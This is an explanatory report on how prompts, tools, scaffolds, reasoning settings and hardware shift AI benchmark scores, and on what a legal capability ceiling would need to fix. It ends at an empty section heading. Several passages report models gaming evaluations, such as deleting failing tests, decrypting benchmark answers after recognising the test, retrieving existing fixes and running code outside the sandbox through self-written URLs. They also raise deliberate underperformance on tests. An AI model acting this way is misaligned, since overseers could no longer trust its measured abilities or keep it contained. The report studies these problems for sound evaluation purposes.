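# How prompts, tools, scaffolds and repeated attempts change measured AI capability, and what a legal capability ceiling must specify

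## What a capability score measures

A capability score is the result an AI model gets on a set of test tasks, usually the share it completes correctly. The score depends on how the testers ran the model as well as on the model itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on a test made of unfamiliar puzzle games, the model scored 62.7% with one set of surrounding software and 98.6% with another, at the same setting for how hard it reasons. Researchers, companies and governments use such scores to compare models and to judge which might be dangerous. A legislature could also write a score into law as a capability ceiling, a rule that forbids or restricts AI whose measured ability exceeds a stated level. If the ceiling were 80% on those puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra would exceed it on one measurement but not the other, and a court could not tell from the number alone which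 measurement should count.

### One task, from instruction to grade

Fixing a bug in a code repository is a common test task that can show where each part of a score comes from. Suppose a date library gives the wrong day in leap years. A user has reported the bug, and the tester has a copy of the code from before the fix.

The model is the trained network, which takes in text or images and returns output. Here it is a large language model (LLM), so it returns text and cannot open a file or run a program by itself. The prompt is the text the model receives, which here consists of the bug report, an instruction to find and fix the cause, and a description of what the model may do. Tools are functions the model can call, such as a file search, an editor or a command line. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Many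 researchers call the scaffold a harness. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an LLM-based agent as a model coupled with a harness.

The run starts when the scaffold assembles the prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns a request to search the files for "leap". The scaffold parses this as a tool request, runs the search, adds the results to the text and sends everything back. The model then outputs a request to read a file and, after that, a proposed edit. If a request is in the wrong format, some scaffolds return an explanation of the mistake and allow another try, while others end the run. If the conversation outgrows the amount of text the model can take in at once, the scaffold must drop or summarise some of it. This cycle repeats until the model submits its repair or the run hits a limit on steps, time or money.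 A grading program then runs the library's own tests on the repaired code. The tests that failed because of the bug must now pass, along with those that passed before.

Each such run is called an attempt, and the score for the whole test is typically the share of bugs fixed. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the scaffold controls how the prompt is built, how the output is read, and when to retry, summarise or stop, yet the score is usually published under the model's name alone.

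The test conditions are everything besides the model and the tasks that can change a score, including the prompt, tools, scaffold, reasoning setting, machine, number of attempts and budget. Some are easy to overlook, such as a limit on output length. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that appears unable to solve a task only because such a limit cuts off its response before the answer. The company that hosts the model can also affect the score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI bodies, warns in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that different hosts may serve the same underlying model "with materially different capabilities".

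### Why a bare number is incomplete

The score can therefore be written as a function of three things,

S(m, c, T),

where m is the model, c the test conditions and T the tasks together with their grading rule. Others have written similar functions for their own purposes. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, treats an agent's score as a curve s(x), where x is the money, time or text spent on the task. The usual published number is then the height of that curve at one chosen budget. If the curve flattens early, the number is a fair summary. If it keeps rising, the score depends heavily on where the tester stopped.

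A ceiling of the form "no model may score above X" fixes T and X but not c. Zhang, Xu and their co-authors showed how much this leaves undecided by running three models of similar strength with three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs from software projects. The minimal scaffold had no retries and no compression of old text. The improved one added both, and the full one also checked the model's work at each step and could return to an earlier state. The step limits, time limits and grading stayed the same.

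| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Under a 60% ceiling, all three models would be legal with the minimal scaffold and illegal with the full one. Under a 64% ceiling, only GLM-5.1 would be illegal, and only with the full scaffold, although GPT-5.4 scored higher with the minimal one. The scaffold can therefore affect which models exceed a ceiling as well as how many. Each score averages only two runs on 100 tasks, so Kimi K2.6's half-point margin above 60% and GLM-5.1's two-point lead, both with the full scaffold, are well within the noise. The increases of 8.5 to 13 points from the minimal to the full scaffold are more reliable, though they come from a single set of tasks.

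One way to complete the rule is to name a single set of conditions, c₀, and require S(m, c₀, T) ≤ X. The other is to name a range of conditions, C, and require S(m, c, T) ≤ X for every c in C, which limits the best score anyone can get within the range. The range cannot include every conceivable condition, because a scaffold could contain the answers, and any model able to copy text would then score 100%.

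These two forms serve different purposes. The International Network's guidance treats constant prompts and settings as right for some comparisons, but notes that an evaluator who uses a prompt poorly suited to a model learns little about what the model could do with a better one. Lawmakers have reason to want both equal treatment of companies and an accurate measure of what each model can do, and a single fixed prompt may not provide both.

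A statute also cannot leave c to professional custom. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request by the US standards agency for comments on a 2026 draft, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". Published research does not supply a reliable default either. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of published evaluations, found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. The paper argues that a capability claim without such details is a claim about one testing configuration.

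The set of tasks, T, must also be fixed, for a separate reason. A score on T supports a claim about similar tasks outside T only if, among other things, the tasks are independent of the model, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) sets out. A model that was trained on the leap-year repair may reproduce it without being good at repairing bugs.

### Successes and failures as evidence

If the model repairs the leap-year bug, it can do so under at least one set of conditions, and no later discovery about prompts or scaffolds will change that. A failure gives the tester very little information about how the model would do under other conditions. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) states that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound, because more training, a new scaffold or a new way of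 interacting with the model might bring success where it had failed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows that GPT-5.6 Sol, with a different scaffold, solved all six levels of a puzzle game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had solved more than the first.

METR's (2024) guidelines on getting the best performance out of a model separate "spurious" failures from "real" ones. A spurious failure can be removed with a small fix. Examples include a scaffold that accidentally cuts off part of the instructions, a model that refuses on ethical grounds, and a model that submits its work unchecked with plenty of budget left. METR recommends that testers fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. A real failure has no obvious fix. For example, the model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept,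 and it may be unclear whether more effort would help. METR called these recommendations informed guesses and had not tested experimentally whether failures fall naturally into these groups. Still, the distinction shows why testers need to read failed runs as well as count them.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts the asymmetry into numbers. The measure is how far a result should shift the odds that a model is capable of something. If a model that lacked the ability would yield a reproduced success only one time in twenty, through some error in the test, then such a success multiplies the odds by twenty. For behaviour that is rare under the test, a failure leaves the odds of "incapable under any elicitation" almost where they were, however many prompts the tester tried. (Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can.)

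Failures still count as evidence despite the asymmetry, and Kaur does not conclude otherwise. If a procedure would succeed 90% of the time with a capable model and 10% of the time with an incapable one, a single failure cuts the odds that the model is capable by a factor of nine. These percentages are illustrative, and Kaur is writing about harmful outputs in safety tests, where the base rates are different, but the same arithmetic applies to fixing bugs. How much a failure counts depends on the effort behind it, and it counts only if that effort would probably have worked on a model that had the ability.

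Successes also need checking. The International Network's guidance lists ways models score without doing the task, such as searching for the answers online, finding a solution file in the test environment or removing a failing test. A model that deletes the leap-year test, for example, has not repaired the library. Even a genuine success does not show how often the model would succeed, which matters if the ceiling is a percentage.

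### Three things a ceiling could govern

The phrase "no model may" also leaves open what the law regulates. It could regulate the model's weights, which are the numbers in the network that training produced. A rule about weights can apply before any sale and to every copy. But weights have no score until somebody adds a prompt and a scaffold, so the rule needs test conditions that the weights don't supply.

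It could instead be the product as sold, meaning the model plus the seller's scaffold, budget limits and safeguards. A regulator could then look up c. But the same weights might be legal from one company and illegal from another, and a software update could put a product over the ceiling without any change to the model.

The law could instead govern whatever others could build from the model. METR's 2024 guidelines give reasons to test for this. A developer may publish the weights, a thief may take them, and employees may modify them. Even when the weights stay secure, a great many people may use the model and try different approaches. People who hold the weights can also train the model further, so the relevant score is the best that any modified version could reach, in any conditions within the means of the people the law is meant to guard against, rather than S(m, c, T) for a fixed m.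 That best score can rise after the test. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) gives the example of a model that uses later models as tools.

The last of these is probably closest to the purpose of a safety law, and it is the hardest to measure. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test can rule out misuse only if the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. They think this is likely when the attackers are amateurs but doubtful when they are states.

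### Two errors

A model can exceed a legal capability ceiling and still pass the test. This usually happens because the test fails to bring out the model's full ability, through a poor prompt, missing tools or too little computing power. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that most agent evaluations cap the computing power an agent may use, and that raising the cap changes the measured capability. Legal stakes also give developers a reason to lower a model's score deliberately. METR notes that outside evaluators may worry that a developer has adjusted a model to fail the specific test tasks while it keeps most of the underlying ability.

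A ceiling can also stop a model that exceeds it only because of help built into the scaffold. ComtradeBench, which tests an agent on collecting trade-style records from an unreliable data service, is the extreme case. Kimi and Claude each averaged 97.5 points out of 100 on the published leaderboard, but a simple script with no language model scored 96.8, so even the script would have exceeded a ceiling of 90.

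*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) traced this to two faults. The scaffold retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result, although these were the skills the test was supposed to measure. The grading program checked the form of the submission but never compared the records with the true ones, so invented records scored the same as correct ones. Repairing either fault alone was not enough. When the team handed the decisions to the models and also graded against the true records, eight models' scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.000 for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B, on a scale from 0 to 1. Few tests are likely to be this badly confounded, but the team draws a general condition from the result. A score measures a model's skill only if the scaffold leaves to the model every decision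 the test is meant to measure. Otherwise the tester should hand those decisions back to the model or relabel the score as the performance of the whole system.

Under a ceiling on products, the relabelled score is the right one. Stopping a product is correct even if its scaffold accounts for most of the score, because the buyer gets the scaffold too. Under a ceiling on weights, stopping a model because of such a score is an error. If the law is about what others could build, whether it is an error depends on whether they could easily write the same scaffold and whether they would need this particular model to run with it. Testing with a bare scaffold makes the law more likely to allow a capable model, while testing with one that contributes more makes it more likely to stop a weak model.

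## Setting the prompt, the reasoning effort and the tools

The prompt is the easiest test condition to change. In 2022 researchers found that adding one sentence to the prompt could more than quadruple a model's score on an arithmetic test. The same sentence does little for newer models trained to reason. Prompts still matter for those models, but testers now have more settings to choose.

### Asking for the steps

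Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Suppose the question is how many books a library has after it starts with three shelves of 24, lends out 15 and gets 6 back. A model asked for the answer alone must produce "63" straight away, but if the prompt asks for reasoning, it can write 3 × 24 = 72, 72 − 15 = 57 and 57 + 6 = 63. A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, and everything it has written so far becomes part of the input for the next token. By the last step, 57 is already in the text and the model only has to add 6.

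In two 2022 papers, changing the prompt greatly raised models' scores without any retraining. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google, put eight solved examples before each question, with the steps written out. Google's PaLM 540B scored 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, against 17.9% when the examples gave only the answers. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, by Kojima, Gu and colleagues, used no examples and added the sentence "Let's think step by step". This raised the score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Under a legal ceiling of 50% on MultiArith, text-davinci-002 would have been legal or illegal depending on whether the tester added that sentence.

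Chain-of-thought prompting has not always improved results. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) reports no overall improvement from it for GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and Alpaca-LoRA on abstract pattern puzzles. GPT-3.5-turbo improved on two sets of tasks, but all the models did worse on a multiple-choice set.

*Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) compares GPT-4's judgements with people's. When the researchers added a sentence asking GPT-4 to think step by step, it sometimes gave no reasons, and sometimes gave them only after its score, when they could no longer affect it. A stricter instruction made GPT-4 give its reasons first, but the correlation with people's judgements was still 0.15 lower than with no request for reasoning. A test record that lists only "chain-of-thought prompt" therefore does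 not establish that the model reasoned before it answered.

By 2025 many models reasoned without being asked to. The second *Prompting Science* report (2025), by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School, tested what effect asking still had on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Models without built-in reasoning improved slightly on average, but their answers varied more, and they sometimes failed questions they would otherwise have got right. Models with built-in reasoning gained little or no accuracy and took longer to answer. The first report, also from 2025, found that politeness and restrictions on the form of the answer helped on some questions and hurt on others, and that it was hard to predict which.

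### From the prompt into the model

ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper behind the puzzle-game test, describes how reasoning before answering came to be built into models. The technique began as external software wrapped around GPT-3. OpenAI then developed it internally, under the names Q* and later Strawberry, and released it in o1. The Foundation expects the best and most general scaffold ideas to be built into models too.

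In 2022 a tester could tell from the prompt alone how a model was set up to reason. Now the developer decides during training how the model reasons, and the tester chooses from a few settings with names such as "low", "high" and "max".

Giving every model the same prompt makes a comparison fairer but doesn't guarantee that the models work under the same conditions. For its official leaderboard, the ARC Prize Foundation sends every model the same short system prompt, a standing instruction that says little more than that the model is playing a game and should try to win. The Foundation supplies no tools, but it acknowledges that a model could be using tools of its own behind the developer's API (the interface through which outsiders send requests), where testers cannot see them.

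### Reasoning effort

The main setting left to the tester is reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at all five of its effort settings. The model's score on the firm's Intelligence Index rose from 58 at low effort to 66 at max, while its output grew from 13.1 million tokens to 143.7 million. The last step, from "xhigh" to max, added one point and raised the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76.

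Raising the reasoning effort can change scores far more on one test than on another. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) ran two OpenAI models in Codex, the company's coding agent. On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-5.5 scored 27.6% at high effort and 50.5% at xhigh, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70.8% at xhigh and 89.6% at max. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 practical command-line tasks, the same increases in effort added only 3.4 and 2.6 points, respectively. A tester therefore cannot measure the effect of effort on one test and use it to correct scores on another.

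The names of the settings also don't reliably show how much computing a model uses. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-5.6 Sol used slightly less computing at max than at xhigh by Rodionov's token-based measure, perhaps because better reasoning let it finish a game with less work.

More effort can lower a score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort on FrontierCode, which tests whether a project could accept the model's code without human edits. At higher settings, its code kept getting more correct, but the model also began to make small changes that nobody had requested, such as a comment in a neighbouring file. FrontierCode fails any solution that touches a file outside the task. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra also got its best ARC-AGI-3 score at high rather than max effort.

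A rule requiring tests at maximum effort can therefore miss a model's best score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch announcement instead reports "the maximum at any effort", which is closer to what a capability ceiling needs. That maximum is biased upward, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be partly luck. A tester can reduce the bias by running the test at every effort setting and then repeating it at the best one.

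A limit on computing that suits today's models may also become too tight for later ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that newer models gain disproportionately from extra computing. If the test and its limit stay the same, the gap between a model's score and what it could do with more computing can therefore widen over time.

### Wording and format

Before models reasoned by default, even punctuation could change a score. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied details such as capital letters, spacing and the mark between a label and its text, while keeping the content of the question the same. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a small model from Meta, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. Typical gaps were smaller, but a gap this large makes a score from a single format hard to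 interpret.

Later work traced much of this sensitivity to the grading. Some grading programs compare only the probabilities the model assigns to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token, and a change of layout can shift those probabilities even if the model would have written the right answer. Others search for an exact string and reject correct answers that are worded differently. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six tests with twelve prompt templates. When a language model judged whether each answer was right in meaning, the differences between templates shrank substantially and the ranking of the models became more stable. If a score jumps after a change of format, the tester should read some of the rejected answers before concluding anything about the model.

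Prompt wording still matters when the grading rule covers behaviour that a short instruction can change, as in FrontierCode. Anthropic found that an instruction to be brief reduced Fable 5.1's unrequested edits, but it reported the model's score without that instruction. OpenAI ran Astra with an added message telling it to avoid unrelated cleanup and unnecessary test files. OpenAI says the message resembles one in Codex and that it did not optimise the wording for the test. On the extended version of FrontierCode, OpenAI lists Astra at 64.5%, Fable 5.1 at 63.6% and the older Fable 5 at 64.9%. Gaps this small could be due to the added message as easily as to differences between the models.

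Chance alone can produce differences of that size. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. A score from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The variation remained even at the setting meant to make a model's output as predictable as possible. They warn that a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise. Attributing such a gain to a new prompt therefore requires repeated runs of both the old prompt and the new one.

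### An instruction to stop

Rodionov's main experiment, from October 2026, shows how much one instruction can affect models that already reason. He gave the same agent two versions of the instruction and left its code and tools unchanged. The ordinary version was "Continue working until you have completed your task." The other told the agent to continue while it was confident, and otherwise to "stop and report it back to me before taking further action".

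Nobody read the reports. Each time the agent stopped, a simple program resumed the conversation with a reminder of the goal and a suggestion to reread the task description if necessary. It gave no advice about the problem. The same program ran with the ordinary instruction, but that agent had less reason to stop and trigger the reminder. The table gives the scores in percent, first with the ordinary instruction and then with the stop-and-report instruction, averaged over two or three runs of each test.

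| Model and effort | ARC-AGI-3, public games | AGI Maze | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 → 34.9 | 50.9 → 51.6 | 79.4 → 80.3 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 50.5 → 52.4 | 63.3 → 66.7 | 82.8 → 83.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 70.8 → 77.3 | 60.4 → 63.3 | 84.3 → 86.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 89.6 → 91.0 | 69.4 → 71.9 | 86.9 → 85.4 |

The maze results are the best evidence that the instruction helps beyond ARC-AGI-3, because Rodionov developed it on that test and did not use the 106 mazes to choose it. The smallest maze gain, for GPT-5.5 at high effort, is doubtful. The model's efficiency-weighted score rose with the instruction, but it solved 50 mazes within the original move limit, down from 54 without the instruction. On Terminal-Bench, one task is worth 1.1 points, so the changes amount to two tasks at most, and they are not all in the same direction.

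The agent's token-based cost also rose, by 2% to 52% on ARC-AGI-3 and by 7% to 40% on the mazes. The experiment cannot show whether the instruction helped the agent use what it already knew or simply led it to do more reasoning. The instruction's effect also depended on the program that resumed the work. In a scaffold that treats any stop as the end of the run, the same instruction would probably lower the score.

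Tutorial mazes can change which model scores higher. In another set of runs, Rodionov had the agent solve seven of them, with the maps visible, before the scored maze. With the ordinary instruction at xhigh effort, the tutorials lowered GPT-5.5's score from 63.3% to 58.4% and raised GPT-5.6 Sol's from 60.4% to 62.6%. Only GPT-5.5 would exceed a 61% ceiling if the tester omitted the tutorials, and only GPT-5.6 Sol would exceed it if the tester included them.

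### With and without tools

Several tests from 2026 report the same model with and without tools. The effect ranges from a nearly tripled score to almost nothing.

| Test | Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography | Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% |
| Chartography | Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% |
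| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% |
| ArXivMath, June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 91.3% | 93.9% |

The Chartography and ArXivMath scores come from Anthropic. R&D World (2026) compiled the first three pairs for Humanity's Last Exam from the developers' own publications, and Vellum, a software company, reports the pair for Fable 5.1.

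Chartography has 100 questions about unusual charts, such as wind roses and survival curves. The tools were an image cropper and a small computer with the image file and standard software libraries, which let a model enlarge part of a chart, measure distances in pixels and calculate the value. The tools also reduced the score gap between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 from 13 points to about 3, so a tester who saw only the scores with tools would think the two models were nearly equal at reading charts.

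Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 difficult questions across dozens of subjects. In the table, models that scored higher without tools gained less from them, perhaps because they already knew more of what a search would have found. Results from different companies are only loosely comparable, because "with tools" does not refer to a standard set of tools. ArXivMath takes its problems from recent research papers. Mythos 5.1 solved over nine in ten of them without tools, and since there are only 49 problems, its gain from tools amounts to little more than one problem.

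Whether a tool reveals an ability or replaces it depends on which ability the law is about. If the law is about extracting correct figures from charts, the right score for Fable 5.1 is 86.2%, because the model itself decided where to crop and what to calculate. If the law is about reading an image unaided, the right score is 42.6%. Replacement is clearer when a model multiplies two twelve-digit numbers with a line of Python, because the model writes the code and the computer does the multiplication. If the test was meant to measure multiplication, the score measures the whole system, not the model alone, as with the ComtradeBench scaffold. For a ceiling on dangerous abilities, the score with tools is usually the relevant one, because anyone who misuses a model can give it a command line and a search engine.

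A leak is different, because the tool supplies the answer to the test question itself. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, audited runs on SWE-bench Pro, a test built from real software projects. It found that in 63% of Opus 4.8's successful repairs at max effort, the model had retrieved the existing fix rather than worked one out. When Cursor sealed each project's history of code changes and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

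Opus 4.8 could probably have written a working repair itself in most of the cases where it looked one up. If the audited runs are the ones behind the 87.1%, retrieved fixes account for about 55 of those points, yet the restrictions lowered the score by only 14. Some of those 14 points may reflect the loss of legitimate help, such as online documentation.

Some tests measure how well a model searches, so search can't be turned off for them. On one such test, BrowseComp, Anthropic (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised the test, then located the encrypted answers and decrypted them. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocks websites known to discuss the questions, uses another model to check every transcript for signs of a retrieved answer, and marks confirmed cases wrong. It also stopped letting the model open web addresses that the model had written itself. In internal testing,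 a model could use such addresses to run its code on public web services, outside the test machine.

The "off" setting may not work either. Rodionov had disabled web search in Codex, but another feature still provided a route to it. He could detect attempts to use that route only because he had kept the logs, which showed them in 15 of 8,424 task runs, and he discarded every complete set of runs that contained one.

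### Memory, processors and time

A coding agent's score can also depend on the machine it works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (February 2026) tested this by running Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of each task's stated memory and processor allowance to no cap at all, while keeping everything else the same. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than under strict enforcement, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

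More resources reduced infrastructure errors, such as the system shutting down a program that briefly needed too much memory. These errors caused 5.8% of runs to fail when the stated allowance was strictly enforced, 2.1% at three times the allowance, and 0.5% without a cap. The score did not change significantly between strict enforcement and three times the allowance, probably because many of the runs saved from these errors would have failed anyway.

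Most of the 6-point gain came above that level, where errors could fall by only another 1.6 points, so fewer crashes alone cannot explain it. *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), ZenML's summary of the experiment, explains that the larger allocations helped agents solve problems they could not solve before.

Extra memory can do this because it changes which solutions work. Suppose a task asks for a statistical model of a large data file. One agent installs a full data-analysis package and loads the whole file at once. Another writes a short program that reads the file line by line. On a small machine, the system kills the first agent's installation and only the second agent can succeed. On a large machine both approaches work, and the first may be quicker and less prone to mistakes. A tight limit therefore tests whether an agent can get by with little memory as well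 as whether it can solve the problem. For a safety law, a generous limit is usually more informative, since needing a few more gigabytes of memory would not stop anyone who wanted to misuse a model.

Limits on time and length can distort a score in the same way. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on a test of attacks on 20 recent browser vulnerabilities, and attributes that score to the test's limit of 300 turns, or exchanges between model and scaffold. The model scored 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits.

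Test designers can remove much of this distortion. The Terminal-Bench project adopted Anthropic's method for version 4.0. The designers first ran each task with ample resources, then chose an allowance that no longer affected the results. They also gave every task an eight-hour time limit. The leading models now rarely or never run out of time. However, Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did, and it also reached the output-length limit, which the designers had not raised.

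The results suggest that test conditions add little noise once the tester sets them generously and keeps them fixed. Anthropic measured Claude Opus 5 at 52.3% on version 4.0 with its own scaffold, Claude Code, and the public leaderboard lists it at 51.8% with the same scaffold. For Fable 5 the two figures are 42.0% and 44.5%. Anthropic considers both differences within the noise, though it thinks which company hosts the test machines may still affect a few tasks.

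### What the tester must write down

A second tester should be able to repeat the measurement from the record alone. For the prompt, the reasoning effort and the tools, the record needs at least the following.

| Condition | What to record |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The full text of every instruction and example, including messages the scaffold sends during the run; the required answer format; the rule or program that grades the answers; the tasks on which the tester developed the prompt |
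| Reasoning effort | The exact model version and the date; every setting the tester tried, with its score; the limit on output length; the tokens the model actually used |
| Tools | What each tool can do; which websites and files the tester blocked; how the tester checked the logs for leaked answers and scored those runs |
| Machine and limits | Processors; the memory each task can count on, and the amount at which the system kills a program; limits on time and turns; the company that hosts the machines; the number of technical failures; any tasks left out |

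Omitted tasks are easy to overlook. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure problems. The missing 23 are 4.6% of the test, enough to decide whether a model is over a ceiling.

The developer has to disclose what the tester cannot see, including any instructions or tools behind the API and any difference between the version tested and the one on sale. OpenAI, for example, warns that its test results may differ slightly from what ChatGPT produces, because the system prompts and available tools are not the same.

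The record also shows when an old score no longer counts. Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions according to what testers must redo after a change. New tasks and changes to prompts, tools or machine resources require running the models again. A correction to the grading program requires only regrading the models' saved work, and a documentation update doesn't affect the scores. A regulator could use the same scheme if the tester has kept the models' work as well as the scores.

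## Choosing the agent scaffold: what controlled comparisons show

Two testers can use the same model, prompt, reasoning effort and tools and still run the model in different scaffolds. Researchers disagree about how much the scaffold changes the score. In one experiment, changing the scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points. In another, changing the scaffold altered about as many results as rerunning the same one. Much of the disagreement comes from faults and limits that one scaffold had and the other lacked, but some remains unexplained.

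### Four designs

Scaffolds differ in how they carry out the cycle shown in the leap-year repair, from building the context (the text the model will see) to deciding when to stop. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a taxonomy based on the source code of coding agents, sorts these differences into 12 dimensions and treats who directs the cycle as the most basic. In some agents a user directs the work and can point to the right files, while in others the model has to find the relevant code itself, so the search tools matter much more.

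Four designs recur in the comparisons. The simplest is a minimal loop such as ReAct, in which the model takes an action, receives the result and takes the next action. mini-SWE-agent is a minimal loop for coding whose only tool is a command line. It never shortens the conversation, so a run ends when the conversation exceeds the context window.

In a planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes a plan without access to tools, then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out. With the leap-year bug, the model would have to commit to a list of steps before opening any files.

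A multi-agent scaffold calls the model several times in different roles. In METR's Triframe, one call suggests a strategy before each action, several others propose actions, and further calls compare the proposals. Triframe then executes the highest-rated action.

The fourth design is a vendor's own product, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. METR describes both as fairly simple loops with elaborate instructions, including one to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Claude Code can also start subagents, separate runs of the model that search the code or plan next steps. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, counted 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions in Claude Code, 7,000 in the open-source product OpenCode, and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. Each scaffold sends all of its text with every call to the model.

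### Large differences

The 28-point difference comes from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants whose questions require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds: a ReAct loop, a planner-then-executor, and a multi-agent system in which a planner divides up the task, an actor does the work and a rater checks it. Starace planned three attempts at each of 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions.

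On Level 2, Opus 4.7 answered 56% of questions correctly in the ReAct loop and 84% in the multi-agent scaffold. Starace's figures exclude attempts that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's API. Counting those attempts as wrong answers reduces the gap from 28 points to 14. The fault mostly affected the two more elaborate scaffolds, so the smaller gap probably understates the difference.

The scaffolds also had different tools, however. The ReAct loop had a web browser but no text editor. The other two scaffolds shared one set of tools, with a search function instead of a browser, and multiplied Opus 4.7's odds of a correct answer by similar amounts compared with ReAct, about 3.3 and 3.6. Much of the 28 points could therefore come from the search function rather than from how the scaffold organised the work.

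The result for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the three Claude models, is easier to interpret. On Level 1 it answered only 22.6% of the questions correctly in the planner-then-executor, 23 percentage points below its score in its best scaffold. It did clearly better in the multi-agent scaffold, which had the same tools, so the tools cannot explain that loss.

Before collecting any data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but later rejected the prediction. The Claude models fit it on Level 1, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7, again excluding the faulty attempts. On Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest model had the largest. Other developers' leading models had smaller gaps on Level 2, at 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5. All five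 models ran with reasoning turned off, so the gaps could differ in normal use.

Some gaps between scaffolds on public leaderboards are even larger, but there is less control over what else differed. Zhang and colleagues' paper on undisclosed harnesses cites SWE-bench Pro scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% in a standardised scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point gap is about twice the 4.9 points between the best and worst of six leading models in SEAL.

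The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) runs many models on nine tests, usually in two or three scaffolds each. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, a scaffold for repairing code, and 34% in HAL's general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 at medium effort scored 46% in SWE-Agent and 12% in the general-purpose scaffold, and o4-mini scored nearly 48 points lower in the general-purpose scaffold.

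*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) gives general-purpose agents the same coding tasks, prompts and time budgets. It tested seven scaffolds with three models and found that success and cost varied substantially even when the model stayed the same. According to Liu and Han, five scaffolds with one model differed by as much as 27.4 points. They also warn that some of the difference may come from how well each scaffold was connected to the test. One scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter, the code that connects it to the test, and 73.4% with the full one.

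### Small differences

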